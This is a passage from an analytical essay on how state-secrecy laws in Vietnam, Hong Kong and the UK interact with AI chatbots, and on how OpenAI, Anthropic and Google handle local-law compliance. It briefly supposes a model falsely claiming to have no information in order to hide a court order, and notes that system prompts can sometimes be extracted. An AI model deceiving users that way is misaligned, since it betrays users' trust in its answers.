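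That last duty is the decree's main way to put pressure on companies that have no presence in the country. If people use a foreign service to break the cybersecurity law, and the company fails to comply properly with three written police requests within six months, the public security minister can order it to store its Vietnamese users' data in Vietnam and open a branch or representative office there. The company then has twelve months to comply. Once it had an office, the police could summon its staff and search its premises.

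Việt Nam News' *Law on Cybersecurity provides important legal foundation for building a safe, trustworthy* defends the short deadlines mainly as protection against fraud, scams and harmful information. Human rights groups including Amnesty International objected to the previous cybersecurity law, from 2018, because its vague security offences let the police silence critics. The same objection applies to the new law, under which the police both decide that content is unlawful and order its removal. A company with six hours to respond has little time to check whether a document was ever on a list of secrets.

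### Hong Kong's version of the mainland definition

Hong Kong's legislature unanimously passed the Safeguarding National Security Ordinance on 19 March 2024, and it took effect four days later. The Hong Kong Department of Justice's *Safeguarding National Security Ordinance* presents the law as fulfilling a constitutional duty, because Article 23 of the Basic Law, the territory's constitution, required Hong Kong to legislate against the theft of state secrets and other security offences.

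The Hong Kong government has said that it defined "state secret" with reference to national laws. Six of the ordinance's seven fields match those of the mainland statute. The seventh, the relationship between Hong Kong and the central authorities, replaces the mainland's catch-all field.

Winston & Strawn concludes that the ordinance in essence extends enforcement of China's secrecy law to Hong Kong and could cover commercial information. The firm is right about the fields covered but slightly overstates how closely the tests for harm match. Hong Kong requires that disclosure be likely to endanger national security, while the mainland requires only that a leak "may" do harm.

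The difference may not help a defendant much. According to JURIST's *Unpacking Hong Kong's New National Security Law Features* (2024), the law professor Albert Chen expects Article 47 of the national security law Beijing imposed in 2020 to apply. That article lets Hong Kong's Chief Executive certify that information is a state secret, and the certificate binds the courts. A company could therefore lose a dispute over whether a Chinese equivalent of Directive 24 is a state secret without a judge weighing the danger. JURIST also criticises how little else prosecutors must prove. Knowingly acquiring, possessing or disclosing a secret can be enough, while the comparable Canadian and British espionage offences require a link to a foreign entity or power.

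The ordinance has a public-interest defence for disclosures meant to reveal a serious threat to public order, safety or health, or something that seriously affects the government's ability to do its lawful work. The disclosure must go no further than necessary, and the public interest in it must "manifestly" outweigh the interest in secrecy. The city's journalists' association complained that this threshold might be too high, according to the South China Morning Post's *All you need to know about Hong Kong's domestic national security law*. If the radar protected an airport, a reporter might be able to use the defence for disclosing its failures, but probably not its cost overruns. An AI company would have more difficulty using it, because the defence depends on the purpose of the disclosure, and a chatbot summarises a document because someone asked it to.

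### Acts outside Hong Kong

The ordinance's secrecy offences, including unlawful disclosure, can cover acts abroad by people and organisations with ties to Hong Kong, such as residents and companies with a place of business there. The exception is the offence of leaving Hong Kong with a state secret, which can only be committed locally. The ordinance therefore applies to a developer with a sales office in the city, wherever its servers are, but probably not to one without such ties.

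Hong Kong's 2020 national security law punishes anyone who unlawfully provides state secrets to a foreign organisation or individual. Its wording also covers offences against Hong Kong that non-residents commit abroad. Read literally, it could apply to a Californian company whose chatbot tells a French user a secret about Hong Kong.

As of 2025, however, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not officially offer ChatGPT, Claude and the Gemini app in Hong Kong. Microsoft's Copilot and China's DeepSeek were available, and a research centre funded by the Hong Kong government had built a local chatbot on a DeepSeek model. American worries about Chinese access to the technology explain these gaps in availability better than secrecy law does. Many residents still use the three American chatbots through virtual private networks or other companies' apps.

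### What either government can do to a distant company

There appears to be no public case of either government acting against an AI provider over a state secret. This is weak evidence of restraint, because Vietnam's new laws have been in force for less than a year and companies often receive removal requests privately. The best guide to what the two governments might do is how they have treated other internet companies in disputes that were not about secrets.

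Vietnam has shown that it will use access to its market of about 100 million people to pressure foreign companies. Reuters reported that in 2020 state-owned telecoms companies took Facebook's local servers offline, slowing the service for weeks until Facebook agreed to restrict more posts critical of the government. In May 2025 the authorities ordered telecoms companies to block the messaging app Telegram, accusing it of failing to cooperate in fighting crime. Decree 333 now gives such measures a firmer legal basis. Once officials publicly name a foreign service as a violator, Vietnamese companies must help act against it, and the public security minister can order an information system to be shut down. OpenAI and Anthropic both list Vietnam as a supported country, so they could lose users there through such measures.

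Hong Kong has tried threats as well as blocking. In 2022 its police told Hong Kong Watch, a campaign group in London, to take down its website and warned that its chief executive could face prison. Some networks in the city had already blocked the site, but the group kept it online for everyone else. However, YouTube, which Google owns, complied after a Hong Kong court banned certain uses of a protest song in 2024, blocking 32 videos of it for viewers in the city. Blocking ChatGPT would be a much weaker threat because OpenAI already denies access to users in Hong Kong.

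Neither government can easily collect a fine or arrest an engineer in California. Courts usually refuse to enforce another country's secrecy claims. The United States suspended its extradition agreement with Hong Kong in 2020 and has no extradition treaty with Vietnam. The risk falls mainly on employees who travel to either place or have family there, and on local businesses that resell the model.

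## United Kingdom: secrets that were public in other countries

The best-known case of a court refusing to enforce another country's secrecy claim was in Australia, where the British government tried from 1985 to 1988 to stop a local publisher from printing a retired spy's memoirs. For the last year of that dispute, Americans could buy the book while English courts were still stopping newspapers from reporting its contents. In 2023 an English judge made an even broader order, barring everyone who knew about a leaked government list from mentioning the leak or the order itself, although some people in Pakistan and Afghanistan had already heard about the leak.

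### Who must keep a British secret

The main British law on leaks, the Official Secrets Act 1989, is strictest with intelligence staff. 2 Hare Court (2019), a set of barristers' chambers, explains that current and former members of the security and intelligence services commit an offence if they disclose anything about security or intelligence without authority, even if the disclosure does no harm. The same rule covers "notified persons", people outside the services whom the government has formally told they are subject to it.

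For other officials and for government contractors, prosecutors must usually show that the disclosure did damage or was likely to. For an intelligence document, they need only show that it belongs to a class whose release would be likely to do damage.

Everyone else, including journalists and AI companies, may commit an offence by passing on a leaked secret, but not simply by reading one. If the secret concerns intelligence, defence or foreign relations, prosecutors must show that the disclosure was damaging and that the person had reason to expect the damage. They do not have to show damage if the information came from officially authorised phone tapping. According to Oxford University Press's online companion to *McNae's*, a law textbook for journalists, sources are more likely to be prosecuted than journalists, partly because of these differences. A journalist who encourages a leak might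 still be guilty of inciting it.

If the leaked radar report were British, an outsider who passed on its performance figures would run some risk of prosecution. Passing on the chapter on cost overruns would be much safer, since prosecutors would struggle to show that the disclosure harmed the country's defence.

The Act has no public-interest defence, unlike the laws of some other countries. David Shayler, a former officer of the security service MI5, gave documents to a newspaper in 1997 and argued that he had exposed wrongdoing. The House of Lords, then the highest British court, ruled that the sections on intelligence and phone tapping allowed no such defence, and that this was compatible with the right to free expression in the European Convention on Human Rights (*R v David Michael Shayler* (2002), summarised by the London Criminal Courts Solicitors' Association). An outsider's closest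 option is to argue that the disclosure did no damage.

Spying falls under a separate law. The *National Security Act 2023* makes it an offence to obtain, copy, keep or disclose "protected information" for a purpose that the person knows, or ought to know, is prejudicial to the safety or interests of the United Kingdom. The person must also act for a foreign power or intend to benefit one. The maximum sentence is life in prison, compared with two years under the 1989 Act. The Home Office's *National Security Act factsheet* (2023) explains that the new offences replace the Official Secrets Acts of 1911, 1920 and 1939. They leave the 1989 Act in place.

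The two laws differ in how far they apply abroad. The 1989 Act covers disclosures made in other countries only if a British citizen or a Crown servant makes them. It therefore does not cover an American engineer whose model summarises a British secret for a reader in Ohio. This is less clear if the reader is in Manchester, because the disclosure arguably happens where the answer appears. The spying offence applies to anyone anywhere, but its conditions exclude nearly all ordinary use of a chatbot. Even a developer working for American intelligence, which counts as a foreign power, would commit the offence only if they acted for a purpose prejudicial to Britain.

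### A banned book on sale in New York

Peter Wright had worked for MI5 before retiring to Tasmania. His memoir, *Spycatcher*, alleged that the service had planted bugs and carried out burglaries across London, that a former head had been a Soviet agent, and that some officers had plotted against a prime minister. In September 1985 the British government sued in New South Wales to stop publication. The government had done little about other books and a television programme on the same subject from around that time, according to the European human rights case file reproduced by Lexploria, a legal research service.

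In June 1986 two British newspapers, *The Observer* and *The Guardian*, reported some of Wright's allegations in articles about the coming Australian trial. English judges ordered them to publish no more of the allegations. The orders named only those two newspapers, but the courts held that any other paper that knew of the orders and published the same material could be in contempt of court for defeating their purpose. An AI company that learned of such an order today could not safely ignore it just because it named someone else.

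*The Sunday Times* printed its first extract on 12 July 1987, two days before the book went on sale in the United States. The British government did not try to block imports, so travellers could bring copies home. On 30 July the House of Lords nevertheless voted three to two to keep the ban on the newspapers and extend it to reports of the Australian proceedings, including allegations made in open court in Sydney. The majority thought American publication had weakened the government's case but not destroyed it. Lord Bridge, one of the two dissenters, considered the ban futile and predicted that the government would lose at the European Court of Human Rights.

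### Three courts and three reasons

The High Court of Australia ruled first, in June 1988, in *Attorney-General (UK) v Heinemann Publishers Australia*. Britain's claim was in form an ordinary private one, that Wright had broken a contract and a duty of confidence. The court looked at the claim's purpose and concluded that Britain was asserting a governmental interest, the protection of its national security, which arose from "an exercise of a prerogative of the Crown". Courts do not enforce such interests for foreign states, just as they do not collect foreign taxes. On that reasoning, it did not matter whether Wright had broken his word, whether the book was harmful or how many people had read it.

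Britain's status as an ally also made no difference, because the majority thought courts had no workable way to judge how friendly a foreign state was. A New Zealand judge, Sir Robin Cooke, had taken the opposite view in *Attorney-General for the United Kingdom v Wellington Newspapers Ltd* (1988). He thought it would be "anachronistic" for courts to deny themselves the power to protect a friendly state's security, though the New Zealand court also refused to ban publication. Cooke's view has some appeal now that allied governments share so much intelligence. But a court that adopted it would have to decide which governments deserved help, and would probably have to take their word about the danger.

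The Australian rule limits what courts will do for foreign governments, but it does not make publication lawful everywhere. An Australian court would probably refuse a British request to order an AI company to make its model withhold a British secret. The ruling does not stop a company from doing so voluntarily. If a developer trains one model to withhold British secrets from users everywhere, the British government gets the secrecy in Australia that the High Court refused to enforce.

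The House of Lords gave its final ruling on 13 October 1988, in *A.-G. v. Guardian Newspapers (No. 2)*, and rejected the ban for a different reason. It accepted that Wright owed the Crown a lifelong duty of confidence, and that the duty could also bind a newspaper that knew its information was confidential. But that duty ends once the information is available to the general public. Anyone who wanted a copy of *Spycatcher* could by then easily get one, so the ban no longer protected anything. The court also held that a government trying to protect its secrets must show harm to the public interest, which a private person often need not do.

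*The Sunday Times* still had to hand over its profits from the first extract. The House of Lords rejected its excuse that the American edition was about to appear anyway. English law therefore treated the same passage differently depending on whether a newspaper printed it two days before the American publication or some time after. A model usually has no reliable record of when each fact in its training data became public, so it would be very hard for a developer to make a model follow that distinction.

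The Attorney-General later told Parliament that the newspapers had won solely because of publication abroad, according to Hansard (1988), the record of its debates. This was not quite right, because the judges had also found that the articles of June 1986, published a year before the American edition, did no harm to the public interest. In 1989 Parliament passed the Official Secrets Act. Under that Act, an intelligence officer who repeats a published secret can still commit an offence, because damage is irrelevant. A newspaper, however, can argue that repetition did no further harm.

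In *Observer and Guardian v United Kingdom* (1991), the European Court of Human Rights divided the newspaper ban into two periods. By fourteen votes to ten, it accepted the restrictions up to 30 July 1987, when the government was still trying to keep Wright's information secret before a trial. It unanimously found that the later restrictions violated freedom of expression. By then the information was no longer secret, and the government's remaining aims were to protect MI5's reputation and deter other officers from writing books. The court did not consider these aims sufficient to justify stopping newspapers from reporting what people could read elsewhere.

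All three courts ruled against the government, but the Australian court's reason would apply even to an unpublished secret. The two European rulings depend on publication, so they would help a developer whose model summarised a British secret from a book that was a bestseller in New York, but would help much less if the only source were an obscure website.

### The list that nobody could mention

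In early 2022 someone working for the British government mistakenly released a dataset about Afghans who had applied to move to the United Kingdom. Many of them had worked with the British before the Taliban took power in 2021. The dataset contained more than 33,000 records, which covered nearly 19,000 people according to Press Gazette's *Afghan data breach super injunction deeply disturbing for press freedom*. The Ministry of Defence discovered the leak in August 2023, when someone posted part of the data on Facebook.

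The ministry asked the High Court in London for an order to stop anyone from revealing the leak. On 1 September 2023 Mr Justice Robin Knowles granted more than it had asked for, a "super-injunction" that also banned any mention of the order itself. It applied to the whole world. Chamberlain, the next judge on the case, wrote in November 2023 that it was the first such order as far as the court knew, but could not publish that judgment, *MOD v Persons Unknown*, until July 2025. In practice the injunction bound "everyone who has notice of it".

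The order was meant to save lives. The ministry feared that if the Taliban heard about the leak, they would look for the list and use it to find and kill people. Between 80,000 and 100,000 people were at risk, including family members. The ministry at first expected to need about four months to protect them, but the order lasted more than 22 months.

Many people abroad already knew of the leak by the time the order was made. Chamberlain's third judgment, *Ministry of Defence v Global Media and Entertainment Limited*, written in May 2024, lists the evidence. The Facebook group had about 1,300 members, and the post stayed up for four days. British officials in Islamabad had sent a limited warning to about 1,800 applicants and eligible people in Pakistan, and applicants were discussing the breach in WhatsApp groups. Someone had also warned five applicants in Afghanistan, who were expected to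 tell at least 65 families. Several news organisations in Britain also knew of the leak but could not report it.

Chamberlain decided in May 2024 that the order should end. He saw a significant possibility that the Taliban already knew about the list. If they did, the order was only keeping their potential victims from hiding. Some 80,000 of the people affected had no offer of relocation. They would probably still be in Afghanistan when the list came out, unable to prepare without a warning. He also objected to ministers committing several billion pounds without Parliament or the public knowing why. Members of Parliament were free to speak about the leak despite the order, but they could not ask about it because they did not know it had happened.

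The ministry appealed, and the Court of Appeal restored the order in June 2024. In their reasons, published in 2025, Vos, Singh and Warby accepted that the Taliban might already know, but thought that lifting the order would make this virtually certain. They also thought that any public pressure to help more people would come only after the danger had begun. They kept the ban on mentioning the order because they feared a mosaic effect, in which people piece together a secret from separate bits of information. Officials had estimated a 25–35% chance that revealing the order would increase the risk, even without any reference to Afghanistan.

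The order ended because a review undermined the evidence for it. The review, led by the retired civil servant Paul Rimmer, concluded in June 2025 that the Taliban getting the list was "unlikely to substantially change an individual's existing exposure", since they had so much other data. The government itself then applied to lift the order, and Chamberlain lifted it at noon on 15 July 2025. In the High Court's press summary of the ruling, he noted that the media had not mentioned the leak while the order was in force.

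A narrower order replaced it. The latest version, which the High Court issued in July 2026, allows people to discuss the leak but not to publish personal data from the list without consent. Anyone who has the data must hand it over or destroy it within seven days if the ministry asks, though the ministry needs the court's permission to ask lawyers or the journalists involved in the case.

### A developer that has not been told

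A language model trained on the American edition of *Spycatcher* could have given readers in London information that their newspapers could not print. The Afghan leak was different because little of the discussion was public. A model's training data might have included the Facebook post, but probably not messages in private WhatsApp groups. If a Pakistani news site had reported the leak in September 2023, however, a model trained on that report would have repeated it to a user in Manchester, and its developer in California would not have known that an English court had forbidden this.

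The developer would not have been in contempt, because the order bound only those who knew of it. But the developer also could not have trained the model to comply. Developers base most of the rules they build into models on published laws or requests from officials. A super-injunction stays secret from anyone the government has not chosen to tell, so even a developer determined to obey British law would have missed it.

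The ministry could have told the developer. It had wanted an injunction partly to serve it quickly on any news organisation that found out. Cornerstone Barristers' *High Court Discharges Super Injunction Over MoD Data Leak Involving Afghan Nationals* (2025) says that Barings Law, a firm preparing claims for people affected by the leak, also received the order and a warning that it was bound by it. But telling an AI company would have spread the secret further. Engineers would have needed to know roughly what to block, and might have written it into a filter or a system prompt, which users can sometimes extract. Chamberlain already thought the secret would eventually come out, partly because of the number of journalists and lawyers who knew it.

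Once told of the order, the larger American developers would have had good reason to comply, because several have offices in London and an English court could fine them far more easily than a Vietnamese court could. Yet the usual ways of complying would have given the secret away. A model that discussed every part of the Afghan relocation scheme except data leaks would have attracted attention, and telling users that a court order was the reason would have broken the order. If the developer had blocked the answer only in Britain, anyone could have compared it with the answer in France. The developer could have hidden the order only by suppressing the subject everywhere, which would have applied an English order to the whole world, or by making the model falsely claim to have no information, which would have meant lying to users.

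Developers can read the current order because it is public. But they cannot easily filter out names from a list they do not have, and the ministry could hardly send them the list. If a developer found the list in its training data, it could delete the file within seven days. Removing what the model had learned from it would be much harder, and nobody could recall copies of an open-weight model.

### Where a model differs from a book

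The judges in the *Spycatcher* cases had a fixed text to read, as Judge Warren did with Morland's article, but a model can word the same secret in many ways. A court order usually covers information rather than particular words, so paraphrasing a secret does not make it lawful to disclose. A filter that searches for "Afghan data breach" might miss an answer about "a mistake with the relocation spreadsheet".

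A model's ability to combine scattered facts would have mattered here too. While the super-injunction was in force, a government lawyer told an open court in a separate case that an order prevented her from disclosing a relevant matter. Other cases brought by Afghan applicants included closed hearings. Chamberlain worried in November 2023 that observers who learned of the order might "put two and two together". A model with access to court reports could have done this for any user who asked why so many of the hearings were secret. A correct guess from public sources probably breaks no duty of confidence, because nobody entrusted the secret to the developer, but it could have been as dangerous to the people on the list as a leak.

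Translation changes who can read a secret. The House of Lords asked whether anyone who wanted *Spycatcher* could readily get it. Most people in Britain could not find or read a post on a small website in Dari, one of Afghanistan's main languages, but a model that can search and translate would let them. A court would then have to decide whether information counts as public when people need such a tool to reach it. The ministry had the opposite worry, since a model could also have translated an English report for someone working for the Taliban.

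Finally, a model can invent an entry, unlike a copy of the list. Asked whether a particular Afghan was on the list, a model that had never seen it might still say yes. That person could be in danger if the Taliban believed the answer. The 2026 order would probably not cover the invented entry, because it would not have come from the data.

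## OpenAI's rule on local law, and answers that differ by country

OpenAI instructs its models to obey local law and to tell users in each answer what kind of information the law has kept out. An order like the Afghan super-injunction would make it illegal to follow the second instruction. OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave, has no separate category for state secrets, so the rule on local law is the main way a country's secrecy law can change what ChatGPT tells people.

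### From "illegal activity" to "local law"

The first version of the Model Spec, from May 2024, told the model not to "promote, facilitate, or engage in illegal activity". In its example, the model should refuse to give tips for getting away with shoplifting, but should tell a shopkeeper which methods to look out for. Theft is a crime everywhere, so the example didn't show what the model should do where laws differ. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) acknowledged in a note that legality may depend on context, "such as the jurisdictions in which the developer and user are located".

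In the Model Spec, a "developer" is a customer who builds an application on OpenAI's models, not OpenAI itself. The note therefore refers to the law of both the developer's country and the user's, without ranking them. If someone in Hanoi uses an Australian company's app, those are Australian and Vietnamese law.

In February 2025, OpenAI's rule "Comply with applicable laws" belonged to the highest level of authority, then called Platform, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* explain that in September the company renamed that level Root and put it above the System level, which had previously had equal authority. In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, the rule is at the System level, one level below Root.

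OpenAI (2025) also changed the wording, telling the model to operate within "applicable legal constraints, including applicable local law for local deployments of models". The 2024 rule was mostly about not helping users break the law, which the October 2025 version covers in a separate root rule against facilitating illicit behaviour. The newer rule on local law is more about what OpenAI has to do to operate in a country. OpenAI says it wants to serve all of humanity, and so has to work within the law wherever it does so. Internet companies have long used much the same argument to defend censoring their services in particular countries. The argument has no natural limit, because some access is nearly always better than none. OpenAI tries to set one by making the rule subject to its "red-line principles", a short list of commitments at the start of the document.

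The latest version of the Model Spec came out on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a reorganisation around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the red lines unchanged and the order of authority essentially the same. But in explaining the purpose of root rules, OpenAI now puts more emphasis on preventing violations of "applicable laws" and less on preventing physical harm. Mowshowitz thinks this is a change for the worse. It is a change of degree, since the 2025 version already listed breaking the law among the things root rules should prevent. Still, nothing can override a root rule, so the more OpenAI relies on root rules to enforce "applicable laws", the more it matters which country's laws it means.

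### What outranks local law

The October 2025 version has five levels of authority: root, system, developer, user and guideline. OpenAI can change a system-level rule by sending the model a system message, but users and business customers cannot. OpenAI says it needs this level because some rules should vary with the product or with user characteristics such as age. The system level is therefore a sensible place for a rule about local law, since system messages can differ by country.

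Because the rule sits below root, a local law also should not be able to make the model do something a root rule forbids. Suppose the ministry's country passed a law requiring chatbots to help find the journalists who published the leaked radar report. The root rule on privacy forbids the model from giving out people's private information, such as a personal phone number, and the red lines forbid helping with persecution or mass surveillance. OpenAI would have to refuse under its own rules.

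However, most root rules stop the model from producing something, so they rarely conflict with secrecy laws, which require it to withhold something, such as the radar report. The red lines include one relevant promise, that people will have easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information, and under the rule on local law, models will still provide it where the red lines require. If the report showed that an airport's radar could not detect small aircraft, the model should arguably warn people even if local law forbade it, but the promise would not cover the chapter on cost overruns.

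OpenAI also requires the model to preserve users' ability to form informed opinions when the law changes its answers. This is hard to reconcile with a law that hides a defence ministry's wasteful spending from the people who will vote on its budget. OpenAI's main remedy is to require the model to tell the user, in each response, what type of information it has removed because of the law and why, without revealing that information. The model must also identify anything it has added for legal reasons.

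The duty covers only omissions that go "above and beyond" the Model Spec's own limits. A model that leaves out the cost overruns because of the ministry's secrecy law must explain the legal reason to the user, but it need not do so when it refuses to explain how to build a nuclear weapon, because a root rule forbids that answer whether or not a law does too. The duty works badly if OpenAI complies with a law by filtering the training data, since a model usually cannot report a gap in what it learned.

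### The exemption missing from the February 2026 post

OpenAI's red lines limit localisation, its term for adapting ChatGPT to a country. Localisation must never override any principle above the guideline level, "except as it relates to legal compliance". In *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), a post about its work with governments, OpenAI restates the limit without this exemption. It promises that localisation may affect language or tone but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented".

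The exemption could matter a good deal, because it might let a sufficiently demanding law override objectivity. OpenAI confirmed in March 2026 that objectivity and truthfulness are user-level defaults, so they rank above guidelines and the limit protects them. Without the exemption, no local version of ChatGPT could give a slanted account of a border war, even if local law required one. A copy on the programming site CSDN shows that the December 2025 version still had the exemption, seven weeks before the post appeared. Mowshowitz found the red lines unchanged in October 2026, so the exemption has probably survived.

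The post may be a loose summary. Its next paragraph describes how ChatGPT will tell users about content omitted for legal reasons, so OpenAI clearly expected the law to change some answers. But omitting facts also changes an answer's balance. A summary of the radar report without the chapter on costs would describe the engineering problem but not that the ministry paid too much. OpenAI cannot keep the post's promise in any country where it omits relevant facts to comply with the law. The Model Spec is more candid than the post, but a government official or a journalist is more likely to read the post.

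OpenAI probably did not intend the exemption in the Model Spec to let legal compliance override root rules, although the exemption might seem to do so when read alone. Elsewhere the document puts root rules above everything else, and the red lines against severe harm apply to all deployments.

OpenAI has so far described only mild localisation, such as a pilot in Estonia that adapts students' ChatGPT to the local curriculum and teaching methods. But the company also reports that governments want to build "sovereign AI" with it, and that few countries can develop the most advanced models themselves. A government negotiating a national version could ask for secrecy restrictions in the deal, before any regulator had written to the company about a particular document.

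### A leaked report pasted into ChatGPT

The Model Spec restricts several kinds of content, including sensitive personal data and instructions for weapons, but makes an exception for text that the user supplies. The model should agree to limited requests to translate, paraphrase, summarise or reformat such text, even if it would not have produced the same material. OpenAI reasons that transforming the text adds little risk because the user already has it, and that other tools can do many of these tasks. The model should also assume that the user has permission to provide the text.

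If a user pastes in the leaked radar report, the model may not need the exception. None of the restricted categories covers information just because a government has classified it, so a chapter on costs is ordinary text under the Model Spec. The exception becomes useful if the report also contains personal details, such as the names and phone numbers of the engineers who complained. In OpenAI's example, a user uploads an alumni directory, and the model should extract names and phone numbers from it.

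Under the exception, the model may use only what the user has supplied, and may not add dangerous detail or fill in missing parts of restricted content. If the ministry had blacked out a passage on how to disable the radar, the model could summarise the surrounding text but should not reconstruct the passage. The model also may not use a link or a title to fetch restricted material. It could still read a news page about cost overruns, because those are not restricted.

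The exception applies only to the policies on restricted and sensitive content, so the model should still follow the rule on local law and any other policy that forbids an answer. The three people who asked about the radar report could therefore get different answers. The users in the newspaper's country and the uninvolved country should get a full summary. The user in the ministry's country might get a shorter one, with a notice that local secrecy law required the model to leave out the performance figures, even though this user already has the complete report.

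The omission would then protect almost nothing from that user, which is OpenAI's own argument for the exception. It might still protect OpenAI, because a law against passing on a secret may apply even if the recipient already had it. The company also has more to lose in a dispute with the ministry than the user has from a shorter summary.

If the user instead asks for help getting more documents, such as how to persuade an official to copy secret files, the root rule against facilitating illicit behaviour should lead the model to refuse, wherever the user is. American prosecutions suggest the same distinction between reading a leak and procuring one. But the model should not try to catch leakers, because OpenAI forbids it to enforce the law on its own initiative. The company itself monitors conversations and may report some imminent threats to the police after a human has reviewed them.

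### What Anthropic and Google have published

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies more on judgement than OpenAI's document does. Claude is meant to behave as a conscientious professional would, which includes following relevant laws, and to weigh the rule of law and legitimate authority alongside many other values, including privacy and access to information. The constitution does not explain how to choose between two countries' laws, and it ranks local law against its other principles less precisely than OpenAI's document does.

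A conscientious professional in Hanoi would treat a leaked government document differently from one in Stockholm, so if a model is told to act like such a professional, someone still has to decide which country's. The advantage of Anthropic's approach is that Claude can consider how harmful a disclosure would be and how widely the information has already spread, as the European courts did with *Spycatcher*. The disadvantage is that nobody can predict the answer from the text. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, Mowshowitz praised OpenAI's first version partly because a published specification lets people tell whether a response is what the company intended. That is harder to tell when the model has a list of values to weigh.

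Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should tell users what it cannot help with, even if it cannot say why, so that they can look for help elsewhere. This applies whatever a business customer instructs. The rule is weaker than OpenAI's duty to give a reason, and it leaves Claude freer to withhold a confidential reason.

Google's prohibited use policy for generative AI forbids people to use its models to violate applicable law. This rule for users gives little idea of what Gemini will do when laws conflict. Google's older services are a better guide. When a government asks Google to remove content that is illegal locally but does not break the company's own rules, Google usually restricts it only in that country. Google publishes statistics on these requests, and national security is among the reasons governments give most often.

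Unlike OpenAI's, Google's guidelines for Gemini do not appear to require the model to explain each omission made for legal reasons. In 2024 Google restricted Gemini's answers about elections, starting in a few countries that were about to vote, including India. When users asked about candidates, Gemini replied that it was still learning how to answer and told them to try Google Search. This made clear that they were not getting an answer, but it was a poor explanation of a deliberate policy.

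### How a company works out where a user is

Services usually infer a user's country from their internet address, using commercial databases. The match is generally reliable at the country level, but a virtual private network (VPN) can make a user in Hanoi appear to be in Paris, and an employer's network can do the same by accident. Mobile roaming often causes a similar error. A French visitor's phone in Hanoi may send its traffic through its home operator and so appear to be in France, even though the visitor is subject to Vietnamese law.

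Account details, such as the phone number, payment card or app store that someone used to sign up, change less often and show where the person normally lives. But they give the wrong result for travellers and for emigrants who kept their old card. A company that combines the signals needs a rule for when they disagree. If it applies the strictest law that any signal points to, a Vietnamese student in a Paris library may lose access to documents that everyone else there can read.

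Even knowing exactly where a user is would not show whether they have a duty to keep a secret. Britain's 1989 Act depends partly on citizenship, Hong Kong's ordinance on ties such as residence, and American secrecy rules mainly on whether someone works for the government. A chatbot normally checks none of these. Geoblocking by internet address therefore treats a tourist and a defence official in the same city as if they had the same duties.

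A separate deployment avoids some of this guesswork. If a ministry or school system runs its own version, it knows who its users are and can apply the same rules to all of them. An Estonian student on an exchange in Madrid could keep the Estonian version of ChatGPT, because the student's account would be tied to a school rather than a place. In September 2025, Anthropic restricted access by ownership, barring companies that are majority-owned by firms from countries it does not serve, such as China, even if they operate elsewhere.

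This becomes harder when another company stands between the model's developer and the user. Many businesses use OpenAI's models through its API, an interface that lets their software send requests directly. OpenAI notes that a model used this way cannot detect whether the business has a separate end user, let alone where that person is. If the Australian company sends its requests from a server in Sydney, OpenAI may have no indication that the user is in Hanoi.

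API customers can also avoid the duty to explain omissions. A news company in Vietnam could tell the model not to discuss internal Party documents. The model would treat this as an ordinary business instruction, like a recipe app's instruction not to discuss sport, and the user might see only that the subject was unavailable. OpenAI encourages its business customers to adopt the red lines on transparency but does not require it. It says anyone can use ChatGPT directly for a transparent experience, but it does not offer ChatGPT in Hong Kong.

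Country settings do not apply to copies of open-weight models. OpenAI also released two such models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025 for organisations that want to run models on their own equipment.

Developers can nevertheless introduce country limits quickly when they want to. In early January 2026, people were using Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, to alter photographs of real women and some children to show them in bikinis or less. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok. On 14 January the social network X, which xAI owns, announced that the Grok account on X would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing for users in any country. X said it would also geoblock the creation of such images where they were illegal.

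So X imposed one limit worldwide and made the other depend on local law, which shows that a company can combine the two approaches within one subject. But X did not list the countries where it considered the images illegal, so users could not check how it had interpreted the law. Journalists soon found that the separate Grok app still produced sexualised pictures. A country block works only if it covers every way of reaching the model. A block on a leaked document would have the same weakness and would be harder to build, because software has more trouble recognising a paraphrased secret than a bikini.

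### Removal in one country or everywhere

A court that wants a model to withhold something has to decide whether withholding it only within the court's jurisdiction is enough. Courts have addressed this question in two rulings about Google's search engine, though neither concerned state secrets.

*Google v CNIL* was about the European "right to be forgotten", which lets people ask a search engine to drop certain links from the results for their name. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, fined Google €100,000 in 2016 for not removing such links from all its sites worldwide. Google had offered to hide them from anyone searching in the country of the person who made the request. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in September 2019 that EU law required removal only from the versions of the search engine for EU countries. It noted that many other countries have no such right or balance it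 differently against the public's interest in information.

The court required Google to prevent people in the EU from reaching the links through a name search, or at least to seriously discourage them. By that standard, a country block would not be inadequate just because people can get around it with a VPN. Most people who ask a chatbot about the radar report will not use a VPN to get a longer answer.

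But the Court of Justice also said that EU law did not prohibit worldwide removal, so a national court or authority could still order it after weighing privacy against freedom of information. Nine days later the same court took a similar position on insulting posts on Facebook. The first ruling is therefore a good argument for local blocking, but a developer might still have to do more.

In *Google v Equustek* (2017), Canada's Supreme Court voted seven to two to uphold an order requiring Google to remove Datalink's websites from its search results worldwide. Equustek, a technology company in British Columbia, had accused Datalink, a former distributor, of relabelling its products and using its trade secrets to make a competing device. Google had removed 345 web pages from its Canadian results, but Datalink moved its sales pitch to new pages and went on selling, mostly to customers abroad.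 The court thought an order limited to Canada would have little effect.

Google objected that the order might conflict with other countries' laws. The majority called this theoretical and said Google could return to court if it could show that obeying the order would break a foreign law. Google then obtained a ruling from a federal court in California that Equustek could not enforce the order in the United States, because American law protects search engines from liability for other people's content. When Google took this ruling back to British Columbia in 2018, the judge refused to lift the order. American law allowed Google to list the websites but did not require it to, so Google could comply with both countries' laws by removing them.

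OpenAI would find this test, which comes from *Hartford Fire*, just as hard to pass if courts in the ministry's country ordered it to stop summarising the radar report in every country. It could point to free-speech protections, as the Canadian court allowed, but those usually restrain governments and do not force companies to speak.

However, the Canadian reasoning applies less well to state secrets. Equustek was a private company suing over a private wrong, and the court thought that most countries would also object to what Datalink had done. A defence ministry trying to suppress embarrassing costs cannot assume that other countries would agree. A court order won by the ministry could still bind a developer with staff or property in its country, but a court elsewhere would probably refuse to enforce it, as the High Court of Australia did with Britain's claim in *Spycatcher*.

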